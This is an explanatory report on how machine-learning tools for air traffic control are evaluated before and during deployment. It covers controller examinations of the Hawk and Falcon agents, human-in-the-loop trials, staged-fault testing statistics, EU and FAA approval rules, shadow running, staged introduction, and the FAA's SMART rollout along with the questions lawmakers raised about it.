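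The examination consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and uses a four-point scale to grade four competencies: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. Instructors also grade human trainees on communication and on human factors such as resilience after a mistake, but the team left these two out because the agents send their instructions through a software interface. A certified assessor then reads the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in all four to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and a candidate is unlikely to fail for small errors unless they form a pattern.

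Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, have taken the examination. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon is an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and levels until it finds a safe and efficient combination. Neither uses machine learning, so their results help to judge the examination but don't show how a learned agent would perform.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
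| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor found no loss of separation by either. NATS teaches its trainees to *ensure* separation, and neither agent did so. The assessor noted six such failures by Hawk, as well as one unsafe clearance. In each of the six, the aircraft stayed apart because the pilots and the wind behaved as expected.

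Counting only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score, but with no losses in 90 minutes, the 95% upper limit on the loss rate is still two an hour. The six failures to ensure separation are much better evidence, because there are enough to estimate a rate. If they occurred independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 8.7 an hour. Expert grading can't measure the rate of failures that happen once in 100,000 flight hours, but it can reveal behavior that would eventually cause them.

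The examination also revealed a problem that fast-time simulation can hide. Richard Cannon of NATS explains in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could run in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes this to processing power rather than the agent's method. He may well be right, but controllers would work with the version that has to run in real time.

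Hawk's improvement between January and August is harder to interpret. Its developers used the assessor's comments to make it detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position sooner and give more priority to agreed exit levels. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises. If Hawk was tested on the same exercises in August, they were no longer a hidden test, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

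### How far the examiners agree

If instructors disagreed widely, an agent's grade would depend on who was watching. To check this, the team replayed 19 runs of about 30 minutes, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement in a whole group, was 0.64. For $m$ instructors who rank $n$ runs,

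$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each run's total of ranks and the average total. It is 1 if all the instructors rank the runs identically, and averages $1/m$, or 0.14 for seven instructors, if they rank at random.

The two figures express the same finding. Without ties, the average correlation between pairs of instructors is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of instructors, so seven instructors and a W of 0.64 give 0.58. The agreement is far better than chance, which the team confirmed by shuffling the scores many times, but it is only moderate between two individuals. By the usual formula for pooled ratings, the average of seven instructors' scores would have a reliability of about 0.91. Only one instructor watches each run in the examination, so a centre deciding a close case should use more graders.

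Rank correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one instructor graded every run a step lower than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but they might disagree about who passes. So Carvell and colleagues also compared each score with the most common score for that run. They found strong agreement, and the instructors graded machines as consistently as trainees.

### Three trials of learned tools

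Trials in which controllers work with a machine learning tool have been small, and most tested whether controllers would accept the tool's output. Researchers have given less attention to whether controllers would catch its mistakes.

The SafeOps project studied predictions of go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues worked with five controllers on one case. Arrivals and departures share a runway in poor visibility, and an aircraft takes off between two arrivals. If the second arrival then goes around, it and the departing aircraft climb out on conflicting paths. The team typed in the predictions by hand instead of running the learned model, and displayed them when the arrival was 2, 4 or 6 nautical miles from the runway.

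| Prediction at | If the aircraft really would go around | If it would have landed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 miles | No benefit, because the departure already has its take-off clearance | The aircraft lands as normal |
| 4 miles | The controller holds the departure on the runway and sends the arrival around | The controller does the same, and the landing is lost |
| 6 miles | The controller keeps the departure off the runway | The aircraft lands, but the departure has missed its gap |

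Without a prediction, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other while only 48 metres apart vertically, well inside the local separation minimum of 3 miles or 300 metres. With a correct prediction at 4 or 6 miles, they stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 miles. Correct predictions were useful in this scenario, but the aircraft's weight and approach speed never varied, and Beller and colleagues caution against generalising from the result.

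In the 4-mile row, the controller sends the arrival around whether the prediction is right or wrong, so every prediction appears to come true. The centre could no longer measure false alarms from its own records, and retraining the model on those records would treat its false alarms as correct predictions.

The trial left out missed predictions, which Beller and colleagues assumed to be the same as having no tool. However, the model misses most go-arounds. On 227,044 approaches to Munich, 646 of which ended in a go-around, it predicted only 21% of the go-arounds at 4 miles. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that controllers find this low rate acceptable as long as the predictions that do appear carry 90% confidence. At 4 miles, 87% of them were right. Treating a missed prediction as the same as having no tool is reasonable on the first day,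 when a controller is still prepared for any arrival to go around. After a year with the tool, the controller may have started to assume that an unmarked aircraft will land, which would make a missed prediction worse than having no tool.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes a MAHALO project test of advice on resolving conflicts. The 34 controllers, in Italy and Sweden, each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that proposed turns for two of those conflicts. Its advice imitated the individual controller, imitated the group, or came from a reinforcement-learning model that ignored their habits and optimised the solution. The advice also came with one of three amounts of explanation. Each controller went through all nine combinations for both conflicts,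 making 18 short runs, and could accept the advice, alter it or, in Sweden, reject it. Two controllers' data were faulty, which left 32.

The results varied by scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice that imitated their own solutions, while in one Swedish scenario they liked the optimised advice least. This was partly because the imitations were poor. There was too little data to train a model for each controller, so the researchers built the imitations from whatever regularities they could find, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time. Controllers also tended to respond better to optimised advice that aimed for a gap between aircraft close to the one they normally left. More explanation had no significant overall effect. If anything, it lowered acceptance, probably because it let controllers see that the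 tool was aiming for a gap they didn't like.

These results are useful to designers, but acceptance is a poor measure of safety. The experiment varied the source of the advice and how much the screen explained, but not whether the advice was safe. A controller who accepted everything would have had the highest acceptance rate and been the most dangerous person to give the tool to. Somewhat reassuringly, CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the MAHALO controllers were unenthusiastic about accepting every solution without inspecting it first.

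In the TAPAS project, Valle, Lema and colleagues put a learned conflict-resolution agent on the Spanish control platform and ran three days of real-time simulation with Spanish controllers, described in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*. The traffic came from three summer days in 2019, in two upper sectors over Madrid, and a person played the pilots. At the highest level of automation, the agent carried out its own solutions and the controller only monitored it. The team made the agent malfunction in some of these runs, and the controllers noticed and took over every time, as the team expected of well-trained controllers. The paper doesn't give the number of malfunctions, so readers can't calculate how high the miss rate might still be.

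More worryingly, they also observed that controllers tended to accept the agent's solution even when they disagreed with it, as long as it solved the conflict. That is sensible when the disagreement is about style. But a solution can remove the conflict on the screen and create another five minutes later, and a controller who is used to overruling their own judgement is less likely to stop it.

The same project ran a separate exercise with flow managers, who balance traffic against capacity a day ahead. They were comfortable with full automation and wanted few explanations, since they already rely on a EUROCONTROL program to allocate delays and can't see how it works. The controllers were divided about full automation. For a flow tool, the centre may need little more testing with people than this kind of acceptance trial, because there are hours to correct a bad plan.

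### How controllers come to trust a tool

Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at how controllers decide what to believe. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon. The screen marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its next decision, and it also showed Falcon's plans. This let the controllers diagnose mistakes. For instance, they saw that Hawk was treating one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a problem, when they considered that "basically nothing". They found Falcon's complete plans informative but a lot to take in.

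Seeing the agents' reasoning did not make the controllers trust them. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and repeated errors counted heavily against them. "You build up a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it," one controller said. These findings are preliminary and come from controllers who watched rather than handled traffic, but they suggest that a trial should run long enough for controllers to see the same weakness more than once.

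Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms. The controllers already work with imperfect tools. They learn from experience and from colleagues where each tool is unreliable, check one tool against another in those cases, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone. An earlier study, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), also concluded that the work is safe because controllers know where a tool becomes unreliable.

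Retraining the tool can immediately make controllers' knowledge of when it is unreliable out of date. The invented centre's new version handles the Type T's fast descents well unless the aircraft transmits its descent rate wrongly or not at all, and the controller's screen may not show that this has happened. The centre can easily test whether its controllers know about such failures by asking each of them, after a few sessions with the new version, to write down when the tool is unreliable. It then compares their answers with the failures that the engineers found.

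### What a simulator session distorts

Controllers in a trial know that it is a trial and expect something to go wrong, which makes them better at noticing it. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 studies of pilots in realistic flight simulators and found that expectation had a large effect on how often they missed rare events, such as another aircraft entering the runway. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) found that advanced cockpit displays also made such events harder to detect, which they attributed to complacency and to attention narrowing onto the display. These findings come from pilots, but there is no obvious reason why controllers would not be affected too.

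Sessions are also short, so faults have to come quickly. In the air traffic control experiment in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, the whole scenario lasted 24 minutes, with malfunctions in the last eight. In service, a conflict tool that just meets its target misses one warning every 4,300 hours in a sector that always holds 15 aircraft. Someone who controls that sector for 1,000 hours a year would see a miss about once every four years. A trial with one miss in every 90-minute session has misses nearly 2,900 times as often.

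People monitor an unreliable machine more carefully than a reliable one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research that found complacency more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that the ability to detect rare signals declines with time on the task. A trial with many faults therefore overstates how well controllers will monitor the tool in normal operation, and the more reliable the tool is in operation, the larger the overstatement.

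Loss of skill takes even longer to appear, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of how AI changes expert work, describes the most discussed case, from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. But the review also reports that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. The aviation findings it cites are better established. Automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation, their diagnosis of failures and their decisions about what to do next, which make up most of a controller's job.

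The controllers in the TAPAS trials raised the same worry about a monitoring role. According to Procter and Rouncefield, British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their qualification for a sector. If an agent does the controlling, someone will have to decide whether hours spent monitoring it count toward this minimum. A three-day trial can't settle that question, because all its participants learned the job without the agent.

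Researchers can rarely get enough controllers for laboratory studies of the return to manual control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* needed 204 participants to compare two levels of automation in a simulated sector, and used university students.

### Staging a wrong output

To find out whether controllers catch the tool's errors, testers have to cause some deliberately. They should use failures found in the stress tests, because a spectacular invented fault is too easy to notice. For example, a Type T's transmitter might keep reporting a descent rate of 500 feet a minute, the rate just after it started down, while the aircraft descends at 2,000. In the geometry of the original incident, the tool would then warn only 20 seconds before the loss of separation. The altitude on the screen would still be falling much faster than the reported rate,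 and the test is whether the controller notices.

Before the first session, the testers decide what counts as catching a conflict. A reasonable rule is that the controller must give an instruction that keeps the aircraft apart, and must give it before the tool or the short-term alert prompts it. Each controller should first work several ordinary sessions in which the tool is right. The fault should then come without notice, at a different time for each person. The same controllers should also face an equivalent conflict with the tool switched off, half of them before the fault and half after, with the map rotated and the call signs changed so that they don't recognise it. Without this comparison, the testers can't tell whether controllers missed a conflict because they relied on the tool or because the conflict was hard to see.

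For a tool that recommends instructions, the most useful staged error is a turn that resolves the displayed conflict but creates another with a third aircraft. The trial must also include good recommendations that look equally unusual. Testers must count how many of these the controllers reject, because a controller who rejects every recommendation catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool.

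The number of faults is the main difficulty. If controllers catch all $n$ of them, and each is an independent trial, the 95% upper limit on the share they would miss is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Staged faults, all caught | Upper limit on the share missed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If all 20 faults are caught, the true miss rate could still be about 14%, and if one is missed, it could be 22%. The centre's target for the conflict tool assumes a miss rate of 1%, so a rate of 14% would make the target 14 times as strict.

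Giving each controller more faults is a tempting way to raise the number, but it doesn't help as much as it seems to. After the first fault, the controller is waiting for the next. The results from one person also tend to resemble each other. If five controllers meet four faults each, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, the 20 faults are worth about

$$\frac{20}{1 + 3 \times 0.3} \approx 10.5$$

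independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 25%. The cleanest design has one fault per controller. Twenty faults then take 20 controllers for perhaps a day each, plus people to play the pilots, which a centre can arrange. To support the figure of 1 in 100, it would need 299 controllers and no misses, and even then the result would apply to people who knew they were in a test.

A small trial can measure delays much better than misses. Suppose the 20 controllers act 25 seconds later on average with the tool than without, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. The 95% confidence interval is then about 6 to 44 seconds, so the tool clearly slows them down, even if they all acted in time. Eye-tracking can also show whether controllers still look at a pair of aircraft before the tool marks it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation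 to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that combined eye-tracking with recordings of brain activity to assess a controller's vigilance in real time.

The Type T trial has one advantage over trials of new tools: its participants have used the old version for years and bring real habits. But those habits include a healthy distrust of the tool whenever a Type T descends, which will help them catch the frozen transmitter. The centre should therefore stage the same fault on an aircraft type that the old version handled well, and treat that result as the better guide to how controllers will behave once they trust the new version.

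## Regulatory approval, shadow running and staged introduction

The hypothetical centre now has a retrained model and results from simulations and a trial with 20 controllers. Somebody must accept this evidence before the centre can switch on the new version. In Europe, the centre itself does this, and sometimes its national authority must accept the evidence too.

Under Regulation 2017/373, a provider must notify the authority of every planned change to its functional system, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that together deliver the service. In deciding whether to review the change, the authority must consider how severe the consequences could be and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. If the authority reviews the change, the provider must wait for its approval. Otherwise the provider may go ahead on its own assessment.

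The familiarity criterion suits conventional software better than learned models. The centre's first safety argument for a learned tool will be unfamiliar to everyone, so the authority will probably want to review it. By the fifth retraining the argument will be routine, and the authority could reasonably choose not to review it. But each retraining produces a new model, which may have faults that none of the earlier ones had.

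The provider's argument must show that the safety criteria will be satisfied and will remain satisfied. It must also cover the move into service and the planned degraded modes, and specify what the provider will monitor afterwards. Showing that the criteria will remain satisfied is harder for a learned model, because its performance can decline even if the model itself is unchanged, as airlines buy new aircraft and change how they fly them.

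Since 2023 the EU has had separate rules for the equipment. EASA certifies equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions, while most planning equipment needs only a lighter statement of compliance. This roughly matches the distinction between tools that can affect separation and tools that plan flow. The conflict tool would probably need certification.

In the United States, the FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control. Its Air Traffic Organization assesses its own changes in five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. A panel records the result in a Safety Risk Management Document, which the responsible managers sign. A separate FAA office oversees the process and must approve the controls for hazards initially rated high risk. Major purchases also need an In-Service Decision, which authorises operational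 use.

### What the rules require of a learned model

Regulation 2017/373 doesn't mention machine learning. EASA's guidance on machine learning fills much of that gap. Its second issue came out in 2024, and in November 2025 the agency made a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness that builds on the guidance. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have worked on a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft and ground systems. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The UK Civil Aviation Authority applies Britain's own version of Regulation 2017/373 and has added general principles for AI, including safety, transparency and accountability.

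| Text | Training data | Simulation and other tests | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation 2017/373, EU and UK versions | No specific rule | No set method, but a complete and valid argument | A change that the provider must notify |
| EASA's AI guidance | Complete and representative of the stated operating conditions, with test data kept apart | Tests of the trained model, then of the installed software | Covers models that are fixed before use |
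| ED-324/ARP6983 | Data requirements that trace back to the system's requirements | Evidence at each step from data to installed software | Drafts cover models trained offline |
| FAA safety process and AI roadmap | No detailed rule | Hazard analysis, with tests to support it | Separates "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use |
| UK CAA's AI principles | General principles only | General principles only | General principles only |

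None of these texts specifies how many hours of simulation are required or how far simulated flights may differ from real ones, so the centre has to propose and defend those figures. EASA's guidance would be the most useful in the Type T case, because its requirement for representative data applies directly to a training set full of interrupted descents. An engineer who had to show that the recorded descents represented uninterrupted ones might have found the fault before any controller did.

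EASA also classifies AI applications by how they share work with people, from assisting them, through teaming with them, to acting largely alone. A conflict-prediction tool belongs in the lowest level because it only assists, but a missed warning can lead to a loss of separation. EASA's guidance therefore also considers how critical the function is, which matters more for this tool than its level.

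The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. If the invented centre's model updated itself every night, there would be no fixed version to approve, and the simulation results would apply only to an earlier version. The centre should therefore freeze and number each version, and treat any retraining as a new change.

### Shadow running

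The new version can meet live data before it gets final approval, as long as nobody acts on its output. For the Type T fix, the engineers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They send a copy of the live data to a separate machine through a one-way link, so that a fault there can't reach the controllers' system.
2. They freeze the new version and run it beside the old one. Only the old version's warnings appear on the controllers' screens.
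3. The machine logs every message it receives and every prediction it makes, with the time of each.
4. Each day a program picks out the pairs of aircraft on which the two versions disagreed, and the descents that either version predicted badly.
5. Analysts trace each serious error to the data, the model or the connection between them.

The fourth step gives quick results because analysts can check a predicted altitude even when no other aircraft is near. At 20 Type T descents a day, there are 1,120 in eight weeks. Where a controller stopped a descent early, the analysts use only the part before the instruction.

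Shadow running is particularly good at finding faults in the data connections. An archive may store messages in order, while the live system delivers some late, twice or not at all. For example, if the transmitted descent rate goes through an extra computer and arrives 20 seconds late, a replay from the archive may not show the delay.

Shadow running also helps with situations the simulator can't produce. Eight weeks in one busy sector provide enough real flight hours to bound $q$, the share of hours outside the simulator's range, as tightly as the conflict tool's target requires.

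Shadow running has the same central limit as replay. The traffic follows the controller's decisions, so nobody observes what the tool's advice would have led to when the two differ. If the tool advises $a$ and the controller chooses $c$, the log contains the outcome $Y(c)$, and it contains $Y(a)$ only when $a = c$.

High agreement doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent that issues instructions agrees with the controller 95% of the time, and that a busy half-hour needs 60 instructions. If the agreements are independent, the chance that the agent would have matched the controller throughout is

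$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

In more than 95% of such half-hours, the agent would have produced a traffic situation that never occurred. Where the agent disagrees with the controller, its decision might be dangerous or might be better than the controller's, and the log isn't enough to tell which.

A tool that only warns has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a controller turns an aircraft five minutes before separation would have been lost, and the tool hasn't yet warned. A warning within the next three minutes would still have been in time, but nobody can tell from the log whether the tool would have given one. At one conflict every 20 flight hours, the busy sector has about 18 a day, so the clean test for the tool's target, which needs 9,700 conflicts, takes about 18 months. If the controller acts first in 30% of cases and the engineers leave those out, the test needs about 13,900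 conflicts and takes just over two years.

Leaving out encounters in which a controller intervened also biases the result. Controllers who distrust the old version on Type T descents will intervene early on them, so excluding those flights removes the cases that the change was meant to fix. The engineers can restore these cases by copying the traffic into the simulator just before the controller's instruction and letting it fly on, but they are then relying on simulated descents again. This is still a good use of the simulator, because only a few minutes of each encounter are simulated and everything before that is real.

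### Two British shadow trials

Project Bluebird planned to run its agents in shadow on live London traffic in 2026. The 2026 papers by Carvell and colleagues and by Procter and colleagues describe tests in the digital twin, including some in which controllers watched the agents, so it is unclear from them whether the live trial has taken place. If it has, its most useful result would probably be a list of the ways live data differ from the twin's. Any count of the agents' losses of separation would have to come from the simulator, because no real aircraft would have followed their instructions.

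An earlier trial at Heathrow was much better suited to the method. The control tower is 87 metres high, and low cloud can hide the runways from controllers even when visibility on the ground is good. They then wait for radar to confirm that each arrival has left the runway, which reduces landing capacity by about a fifth. In January 2019, NATS announced a non-operational trial of Aimee, a program by the Canadian company Searidge Technologies. Aimee uses images from 20 ultra-high-definition cameras to detect when an aircraft has cleared the runway, and then alerts the controller.

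Aimee avoids the main limitation of shadow running because it reports whether an aircraft has left the runway, which doesn't depend on what the controller decides next. Radar provides an independent check, so every arrival is a full test.

NATS planned to cover more than 50,000 arrivals. If Aimee never wrongly reported a clear runway in 50,000 arrivals, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors would be about one in 16,700. At Heathrow, which has roughly 650 arrivals a day, that limit would correspond to one false report about every 26 days. The limit would be looser for low cloud, the weather in which the tool matters. If 5% of the arrivals came in low cloud, the sample would be 2,500 and the limit about one in 830.

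### Staged introduction

Once the authority has approved the Type T fix, or decided not to review it, the new version's warnings can appear on a controller's screen. This is the centre's first chance to see what happens when controllers use the tool, so it should expose as little traffic as possible while it finds out.

Quiet hours provide very little evidence, even though one sector at night is the obvious place to begin. The number of conflicts grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of aircraft. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs and three aircraft make only three, so a sector with three aircraft has about 1/35 as many conflicts as one with fifteen. If a sector with fifteen aircraft has 0.75 conflicts an hour, a six-hour night with three aircraft has about 0.13. A month of such nights would test the tool on about four conflicts.

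A month of running at night is still useful for checking that the display works and that technicians can switch back to the old version, but the centre shouldn't count it as evidence about missed warnings. To gather that evidence, it is better to end each later stage after a set number of conflicts than on a set date.

| Stage | Traffic | The stage ends after | The centre withdraws the new version if |
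| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One sector, at night | 30 nights and two rehearsed switches back | The output stops or arrives late |
| 2 | The same sector, all hours | 1,000 conflicts | The tool misses two warnings |
| 3 | Four more sectors | 4,000 further conflicts | The tool misses four warnings |
| 4 | All sectors | No fixed end | Monitoring crosses a limit set in the safety case |

The centre has to set the withdrawal criteria before the first night, because after months of work and with a public launch date, people can explain away almost any single failure.

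The figure of two misses in the second stage is based on the target of one miss in about 3,200 conflicts. A version exactly on target would miss an average of 0.31 warnings in 1,000 conflicts and have a 4% chance of missing two or more. That chance rises to 13% for a version that misses warnings at twice the target rate, and to 82% at ten times the target rate. A staged introduction of this size can therefore catch a serious fault fairly reliably, but it is unlikely to reveal that the tool is slightly too weak. Conflicts in which the controller acted first need to be counted separately here too.

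Some events should lead to withdrawal of the new version regardless of the count, such as a silent gap in the output or a missed warning for an aircraft type that the old version handled well.

**Fallback.** The old version should keep running in the background throughout, so that a supervisor can return to it within seconds. Because the old version still predicts Type T descents badly, the centre has to bring back the temporary stop at 32,000 feet for descending Type Ts as soon as the supervisor switches. Controllers who have used the new version for two months may have stopped thinking about the problem, so the supervisor should tell them about the switch aloud as well as on the screen.

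After the last stage, the shadow machine can stay connected for monitoring and run the same daily comparison. The engineers track the error in predicted altitude for each aircraft type, the share of flights with a missing or frozen descent rate, the number of unnecessary warnings, and, as a sign of reliance, how often controllers act before the tool does. When any of these measures crosses its limit, the monitoring program records it in the safety log, as it would a loss of separation, and the change process restarts. This monitoring would probably have caught the original Type T problem before any controller reported it.

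### SMART, from contract to all 22 centres

A tool that only plans traffic can be introduced differently, as the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) system shows. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 the agency awarded Air Space Intelligence, a start-up, a 12-year contract worth 875 million dollars. The contract covers SMART and a second system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core technology of the national command centre.

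The FAA set out its case for SMART in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Managers have limited ability to foresee the effects of weather, runway closures and the number of flights, so they react to bottlenecks that then spread across the country. The data they need is in separate systems, and they often work from several screens and spreadsheets. SMART puts the data in one place and predicts where demand will exceed capacity, so that the agency and the airlines can adjust routes and departure times before aircraft leave. The airlines' trade association welcomed the contract.

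SMART combines about 200 streams of data. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington study its output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, whose managers accept or reject them. The developer's chief executive told NPR that the AI "does the math" and people decide whether to act, as quoted in iAfrica's *FAA’s New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*.

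SMART is less involved in separating aircraft than some of the official wording suggests. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer beside the existing systems, but also claims that it identifies "potential conflicts" and helps controllers keep aircraft safely separated. These conflicts are mostly between schedules, as when more flights are due to use a runway or a stretch of airspace than it can handle. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the launch that the tool was meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

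Limited use began on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the introduction a "slow roll" and told travellers they might not notice a difference by Christmas. The agency planned to expand in stages over the next few months, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that critics believed the project would not solve bigger problems with air traffic control.

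The next day, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association said that it had not helped to design, test or implement SMART, and so could not assess the tool's effect on its members. Nelson rightly points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* that this doesn't establish that nobody tested it. But it suggests that any tests with controllers did not involve their union, which was well placed to find people willing to criticise the tool.

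After Washington, the agency extended SMART to the en-route centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением по всей территории* (2026). On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced the expansion to all 22 centres.

### The lawmakers' questions

Members of Congress had begun asking about the evidence well before that. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of the worries of one sceptic, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia. A week later, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote to the agency asking it to pause SMART and to answer their questions by 19 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation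 or test reports, and that several sources had told them front-line staff got a few days' notice of the launch or none.

Anyone judging such a change should ask many of the questions they raised. They asked whether the FAA had made an In-Service Decision and completed a signed Safety Risk Management Document, and whether it had waived or shortened any review to meet the September date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, and whether anyone records which recommendations local facilities override.

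The lawmakers also asked about M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. It requires such systems to have testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. Whether SMART falls into this category is debatable, because it is part of how the FAA manages traffic but doesn't control anything directly. The lawmakers asked for the agency's written determination if it had decided that the rule didn't apply. This is a sensible request, since the document would have to include the agency's reasoning.

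They also understood that the Washington launch began a 90-day evaluation before wider use, and asked what data and measures would determine success. Ninety days from 21 September would have ended on 20 December, so the national expansion came 40 days early. The agency may have decided that it had enough evidence, or it may be continuing the evaluation at all 22 centres. AVweb noted that the 10 November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

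On 13 October, 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool and its deployment. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) quotes their concern that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that SMART uses predictive machine learning and not generative AI, the kind known for inventing facts, so that particular concern may be misplaced. A predictive model can still assign high confidence to a wrong forecast of where a storm or a queue of aircraft will be in three hours.

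Three days after the expansion, a communications failure stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. Officials and the developer said SMART was not involved, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials had traced the problem to ageing equipment.

On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote to the FAA again, criticising the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated it, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They asked for the validation data and the arrangements for outages by 30 November, and cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns.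 The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

### How good the evidence for SMART is

Davis reports that, according to transportation officials, SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington. The FAA does not appear to have published a test report, but it has published results showing that SMART helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. One flight from Tampa to Dallas was 42 minutes shorter.

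If the 180 flights cover the whole period from launch to expansion, that is fewer than four a day and about 30 hours of flying time. They also include only flights for which people accepted the recommendation. The agency hasn't published how many recommendations people rejected, or how many of the accepted ones made a flight longer.

The saving of 10 minutes relies on an estimate of how long the original route would have taken, because the aircraft followed the tool's advice instead. A shadow trial has the opposite weakness, since aircraft don't follow the advice and its effect has to be estimated. If the time for the original route was estimated from SMART's own congestion forecast, any exaggeration of congestion would also exaggerate the saving.

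A planning tool makes this easy to fix, because withholding an efficiency recommendation endangers nobody. The FAA could pick half of the approved recommendations at random and leave those flights on their original routes. Suppose that flight times, compared with the filed plan, vary with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With 90 flights in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

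$$1.96 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{90}+\tfrac{1}{90}} \approx 4.4 \text{ minutes,}$$

so a true saving of 10 minutes would stand out clearly. The 180 flights would have been enough to test the agency's main claim properly.

Efficiency figures provide little evidence about safety. Like other flow-planning tools, SMART is not normally safety-critical. Three groups of people see a recommendation before it reaches a controller, who then separates the aircraft as usual. Demanding the 193,000 failure-free flight hours that the conflict tool needs would therefore be unreasonable, and the FAA had good reason to start with small-scale live use.

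SMART could still cause trouble indirectly. ABC News reports that the FAA currently closes off bad weather in large rectangular boxes, while SMART is meant to show the narrow gaps between storms that aircraft could fly through. The boxes waste airspace but also provide a margin. Using the gaps saves time, but if one closes with a dozen aircraft heading for it, their crews will all ask for new routes within a few minutes, and the controller separating them will be at the limit of what one person can handle.

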